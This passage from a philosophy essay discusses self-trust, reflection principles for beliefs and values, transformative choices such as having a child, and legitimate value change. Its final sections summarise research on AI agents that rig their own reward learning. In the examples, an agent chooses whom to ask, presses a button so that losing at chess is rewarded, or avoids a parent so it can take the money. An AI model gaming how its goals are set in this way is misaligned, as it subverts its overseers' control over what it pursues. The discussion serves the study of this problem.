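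However, the bookie in the earlier betting argument could profit from anyone who lacked self-trust, which suggests that Nora's distrust of the pill is a fault. The philosopher Rachael Briggs replied that self-doubt is different from incoherence. *Diachronic Dutch Books* explains that someone who believes a contradiction is incoherent, but someone who believes that he believes a contradiction may simply be wrong about himself. Similarly, Briggs counts failing to conditionalize as incoherent, but not suspecting that one might fail.

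*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) similarly concludes that the betting argument for self-trust relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, a bookie cannot guarantee a profit from a coherent person who conditionalizes, even if she lacks self-trust, but he can still guarantee one from a person who follows any other update rule. So Nora can suspect that the pill will make her irrational without being irrational now.

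### Processes one endorses

Demski answers such cases by limiting self-trust. He says a radical probabilist trusts her next belief only when it comes from a way of thinking she endorses, and a mind-altering pill would interrupt that way of thinking. Under this restricted principle, her present credence in X is y, conditional on her later credence in X being y and resulting from a process she endorses.

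Often a person will not know which process produced her later credence. Suppose Nora's credence that the racecourse will close is .3, and its owner has invited her to look at the accounts over lunch with wine. She thinks that if she leaves with a credence of .9, there is a .8 chance that the accounts changed her mind and a .2 chance that the wine did. If it was the accounts, she should have a credence of .9, and if it was the wine, she should keep her credence of .3. So on the supposition that she will leave with a credence of .9, her credence should be (.8 × .9) + (.2 × .3) = .78.

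A reader asked Demski whether this restriction follows from his axioms or is merely compatible with them. He answered that it does not follow and that he was offering what he considered a sensible interpretation. The reader also asked whether someone could have such a loose idea of good thinking that she trusts anything she comes to believe. Coherence alone does not rule this out.

An exact definition determines a logical inductor's later prices, which gives it an advantage over people. It comes to trust the prices that its algorithm will produce, but not whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the calculation. People have no such definition of their own thinking. Demski grants that we expect to reach better conclusions by doing philosophy, even though we can't say exactly what would count as a proper continuation of our thoughts. Reading another person's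 book, for example, can be part of thinking well or a way for someone to lead us astray.

Nora can at least ask whether a process that changes her factual beliefs responds to the facts. The pill would make her confident whether or not she could fly, so her confidence would not be evidence that she can. The accounts, by contrast, would probably look different if the racecourse were doing well. This question is harder to ask about a process that changes values, because we would have to say what facts it should respond to.

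### The same principle for values

Self-trust has a counterpart for values. On the supposition that Ruth will value X at v after a process she trusts, she should value X at v now. In a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz gives a version limited to changes that respond to evidence, which excludes those caused by "knocks on the head". For example, if you know that tomorrow you will learn something that makes you desperate to travel to Hamilton next weekend, you should already want to go.

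Schwarz derives this from self-trust about beliefs. Suppose Ruth will value the trip at 8 tomorrow if and only if she learns one of several pieces of news, each of which would make it worth 8. Supposing that she will value it at 8 then means supposing that one of these pieces of news is true. On that supposition, the trip's value is an average of 8s, which is 8. Schwarz measures this value by the desirability of the trip and the supposition together, which is the definition of conditional desirability that Bradley rejected. Bradley's definition also subtracts the value of the news about Ruth's future attitude.

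In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) had proposed a different counterpart called Desire Reflection. It requires a thing's present desirability to equal the present expectation of its future desirability. He based it on a maxim, named after the singer Édith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions.

Desire Reflection allows tastes to change in foreseeable ways. You may prefer bananas today, know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow, and order an orange for tomorrow's lunch. You violate the principle if you want a banana for tomorrow's lunch but know that tomorrow morning you will want an orange instead. Nora violated it when she valued the opera ticket at $60 and expected to value it at $50 the next day, even if only her taste in music would change.

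Arntzenius supports the principle with a money pump like the one for the opera ticket, but admits that you could escape the pump by refusing the first trade. He still finds such foreseeable switches in desire "deeply worrying" and compares them to preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

His own argument relies only on a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that conditionalizing on evidence should not by itself produce a violation. To defend it, he imagines a friend who started with the same credences and utilities as you and has since learned more. The friend is not allowed to tell you what he has learned, but he can give you advice. You should take that advice, and you should defer to your better-informed future self in the same way. This is convincing as long as the friend wants what you want. If he had also acquired new tastes, you would need to know whether his advice came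 from the information or from the tastes.

Even the weaker principle fails for desirability in Jeffrey's sense. Ruth valued going to the fair at 8 and expected to value it at 0 after the forecast, although she was going to conditionalize. Arntzenius counts such failures against Jeffrey's kind of decision theory, using Newcomb's problem as his example. Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time predicted that she would take only A. Otherwise it is empty. The news value of taking A alone is (.9 × 10) + (.1 × 0) = 9, and the news value of taking both is (.9 × 1) + (.1 × 11) = 2. But once she has seen what is in A, taking both will seem $1 better, whether or not A is empty.

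Schwarz blames the principle instead. He describes a lottery in which a $1 ticket gives Mary a 50 per cent chance of $1,000. Without a ticket she has only a tiny chance of winning, due to an administrative error. She decides to buy one, and later forgets whether she did. Whether she then learns that she has won or lost, the best news would be that she didn't buy a ticket. So she can be certain beforehand that she will later hope she didn't buy one, even though buying one is obviously sensible. She still satisfies Schwarz's own principle, because on the supposition that she will later value "no ticket" at $1,000, having no ticket means winning for free, which is already worth $1,000 to her.

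Arntzenius could answer that we should measure an act's value by its effects. If Mary has won, she almost certainly won because she bought a ticket, and without one she would have got nothing. By that measure, buying the ticket will be worth $999 to her if she wins and −$1 if she loses, and it is worth the average, $499, beforehand. Schwarz's lottery therefore shows that Desire Reflection fails for news value, but the principle can still hold for the measure that causal decision theory uses.

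Both philosophers support their principles by considering a later self who has learned more and otherwise wants the same things. Neither argument covers someone who expects her basic values to change.

### The prospective parent

Suppose Ruth is thinking about having a child. She isn't keen, but nearly all the parents she knows are glad they had children, and she expects that she would be glad too. She is tempted to conclude that she should have one. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that this kind of reasoning can fail even when the prediction is true and the later gladness is reasonable.

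In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that such choices are a problem for standard decision theory. According to *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023), Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like that you could not have known beforehand, as the first taste of a durian fruit does, and also changes something central to who you are, such as your values. Having a child can do both. Before the experience, Ruth can't tell what it would be like, and she doesn't know whether to judge it by her present values or by the ones she would acquire.

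Suppose Ruth now rates having a child at 4 and staying childless at 6. If she had a child, she would rate having one at 9 and staying childless at 2. If she didn't, her ratings would stay the same. Either way, she would later think she had made the right choice, so the fact that she would be glad she had a child can't settle whether she should have one.

If Ruth trusts both processes, she should rate having a child at 9, supposing she has one, and staying childless at 6, supposing she does not. This favours having a child. But a hypnotist might be able to make her rate a life spent counting gravel at 10, and she has no reason to defer to that rating. So it matters a great deal whether she should trust parenthood more than hypnosis.

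Ruth should trust her later rating in one respect. Parents know what it is like to have a child, and if her rating rose because she had learned this, her later self would resemble Arntzenius's better-informed friend. But her gladness would also come from love for a particular child. A woman who had a baby at fifteen may be unable to regret it at thirty-five because she can't wish that her son didn't exist, yet she may still advise other fifteen-year-olds to wait. Her lack of regret is reasonable, but it gives a girl without a child no reason to want one.

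The pill example doesn't model this, because the later confidence the pill produces is unreasonable. The forgotten dinner is closer, since Nora's later credence of .1 will be reasonable for someone in her position. But Nora can discount that credence because she will have lost information, whereas the mother now has someone new to love and has lost no information.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

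Ruth could also give some weight to both her present and her later values, as Pettigrew proposed in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In Randell's summary of the proposal, Ruth first treats her future ratings as one more thing she is uncertain about and uses statistics or other people's testimony to assign credences to them. She then takes a weighted sum of her past, present and future ratings.

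Suppose the evidence suggests that if Ruth has a child, she has a .8 chance of rating parenthood at 9 and a .2 chance of regretting it and rating it at 2. Her expected future rating is (.8 × 9) + (.2 × 2) = 7.6. At twenty, she disliked the idea of having a child more than she does now.

| Self | Weight | Having a child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at twenty | .1 | 3 | 8 |
| Ruth now | .5 | 4 | 6 |
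| Ruth in ten years | .4 | 7.6 if she has one | 6 if she does not |
| Weighted sum | | 5.34 | 6.2 |

With these weights she should stay childless. If she moves weight from her present self to her future self until the future self has more than about .64, she should have a child.

Ruth still needs a reason to choose one set of weights over another. The corresponding question about beliefs is often easy. If Nora's later self will have all her present evidence and more, and will reason well, then averaging the two credences would be a mistake, because her present credence adds nothing. Ruth's present values aren't redundant in this way. Her wish for a quiet house isn't an estimate of how she would feel as a mother, and if she gives it no weight, she ignores something she cares about.

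Randell objects to the ratings themselves. Pettigrew measures them with gambles between the best and worst outcomes, like the one used to rate the holiday in Bangkok. This method assumes that a chance of an outcome is valuable only as a way of getting that outcome. But some experiences are valuable partly because they are risky. Many mountaineers, for example, would not value a perfectly safe climb in the same way.

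Randell argues that this is also true of many transformative choices, and gives the example of becoming a teacher. Someone who joins a school full of jaded colleagues risks ending up like them. If she still cares about her pupils years later, she can be proud of it partly because she might have stopped. To measure the value of this outcome, we would have to compare getting it for certain with taking various gambles. But a guarantee that she would go on caring would remove the risk that made it an achievement. Pettigrew concedes that willingness to take risks is an imperfect guide to how much people want things, but thinks it usually works well enough. Randell replies that this guide fails for transformative choices because of the very feature that makes them unusual.

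This is a good objection to the method of measurement, but a different method might avoid it. Pettigrew would still need to put all the selves' ratings on one scale, which is as hard as finding common units for Ruth's value hypotheses.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

Ruth could choose the weights more easily if she could say which changes of value deserve respect. Ammann and Bagiński discuss this in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*. Bagiński starts from the usual view that a rational agent should protect its preferences, because most changes to them would make it less likely to get what it now wants. He mentions two exceptions. An agent might change its preferences as part of a compromise that avoids a damaging conflict, or it might have to rethink them because the concepts it used to state them turn out not to fit the world.

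Ammann thinks real agents can't keep their values fixed, because they keep meeting things they have no settled attitude towards. She also regards beliefs and values as the same kind of thing, so every change of belief is also a change of value, though perhaps one too small to affect what the agent does. Bagiński largely agrees but expects the distinction between beliefs and values to remain useful for some purposes. If Ammann is right, agents can't refuse to change their values, so they can't avoid the question of whether a change is legitimate.

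Ammann's provisional criterion draws on ideas of autonomy and self-determination from political philosophy, and she developed it with the influence of advanced AI systems in mind. She admits that strong versions of it would condemn most ways of bringing up children, because parents praise some things and frown at others long before a child can judge their reasons. She takes this as evidence against the strong versions, since an acceptable criterion should count at least some realistic ways of raising a child as legitimate.

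Nobody's values develop free of influence, so a weaker criterion has to distinguish between influences. Ammann does not claim to know how to make that distinction. She adds that preventing a legitimate change can be as wrong as causing an illegitimate one. Parents who keep their daughter away from every book that might change her mind are not respecting her self-determination, even though they leave her values as they were.

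Ammann doubts the common view that whether a change in values is legitimate depends partly on the values it leads to. On that view, a change that makes someone cruel is suspect however it came about. She thinks there is ultimately no neutral ground from which to judge the resulting values, although she calls her position somewhat radical and accepts that in practice we may have to consider them. She prefers to look for processes that correct errors more or less wherever people start, and hopes to learn about them from political philosophy and the philosophy of science.

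We can't recognise a process as correcting errors without some idea of what an error is. In science, a failed prediction often reveals one, but values have no comparable test. If free and patient discussion persuades a kind man to become cruel, Ammann must either find a fault in the discussion or accept the result. Most of us would start looking for a fault because we dislike the result. Her criterion also relies on a value, self-determination, that some traditions rank below obedience or loyalty. People who disagree about much else might still accept the criterion as a basis for living together, which would be a good reason to use it but would not make it neutral.

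The philosopher Agnes Callard has described a kind of change that seems legitimate on almost any criterion. An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she only partly understands, such as an appreciation of fine cooking. She doesn't yet have an expert's reasons, but she senses that there is something worth appreciating, and each meal gives her a better idea of what it is. Her later values deserve more trust than those a hypnotist would give her, because she has been able to assess them along the way. But because she set out to acquire them, it is unclear how far she has discovered that fine cooking is good and how far she has made herself like it.

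### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise condition for separating discovery from steering. It considers AI agents that must learn what to pursue while already pursuing it. A reward function scores each complete course of events, and the agent is uncertain which reward function is right.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is easier, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The child's influence over the answer depends on what the parents would say.

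| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father |
|---|---|---|
| She would say "banker", he would say "doctor" | 1 | 0 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| They agree, and are equally likely to say either | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever the learner does. Requiring a process to be unriggable rules out the first row but allows the other two.

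Rigging can make the learner do worse even by its own standards. Suppose that in the first row, asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because that scores 9 and asking the father scores 1. Yet by both the banker's reward function and the doctor's, asking the father would have been better by 1 point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of loss if its reward functions are suitably relabeled.

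A learning process can satisfy the expectation condition and still have this problem. If the child in the first row tosses a coin to decide whom to ask, each verdict has a probability of 1/2, so a present credence of 1/2 in "banker" equals the expected later credence. If the child then decides to ask the mother, the credence rises to 1 and again satisfies the condition. The condition averages later credence over whatever the learner expects to do, but in an unriggable process the expected later credence must be the same whatever the learner does.

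For a factual question, someone who conditionalizes gets this independence automatically, provided her choice of what to look at is not itself evidence. If Nora's credence that the racecourse will close is .6, she expects it to average .6 afterwards whether she reads the accounts or the planning application. Her valuation of the chapel lacks this independence. It satisfied the expectation condition at $50 because she thought she was equally likely to read either book first, but she can rig the result by picking the book that leads to $90.

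Unriggability is still not enough. In the second row of the table, the child's mother might say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the choice of parent would still determine the verdict. Armstrong and colleagues show how an agent could exploit this in a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent will play white or black, and normally it gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes it get the reward if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will want white to win is 1/2 whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the button.

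They therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix which reward function is right, or how probable each one is, and the learner's actions only reveal those facts. The third row meets this condition because the parents agree, so asking either one reveals what both think. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if we allow a large enough set of possible worlds. The substitute can look strange, though. For the second row, if both parents would say "banker", it rewards the child with one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's.

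They also trained simple agents on a small grid with money to the north, a doctor's stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The agents lost 0.1 points for each step. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It formally remained undecided, took the money and scored 4.9 points by its own reward calculation, although it had earned −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. People sometimes do something similar when they avoid a conversation because they know it would change their minds.

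Armstrong and colleagues suggest a remedy that works for any process, which is to tell the agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if we had never switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a message, but it will learn nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written. In the grid, an agent that had to follow what the mother would say fetched the stethoscope at once and earned 0.9.

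The remedy is harder to apply to Ruth, because there is no fact about what she would come to value if she had no influence on her own life. By Armstrong and colleagues' definition, her decision about a child is also riggable, because she expects to rate parenthood at 7.6 if she has a child and at 4 if she doesn't. This helps explain why her future gladness is such poor evidence that she should have one. But the condition also rules out Callard's aspirant, who starts cooking lessons because she expects them to change what she likes. Their test shows whether someone is learning what to value, but a person can have good reasons to change her values in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance.

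Ruth can still apply the test to the evidence she collects before she decides. If she talks only to friends whose children have made them happy, because she already knows what they will say, she is doing the same thing as the child who asked the mother.
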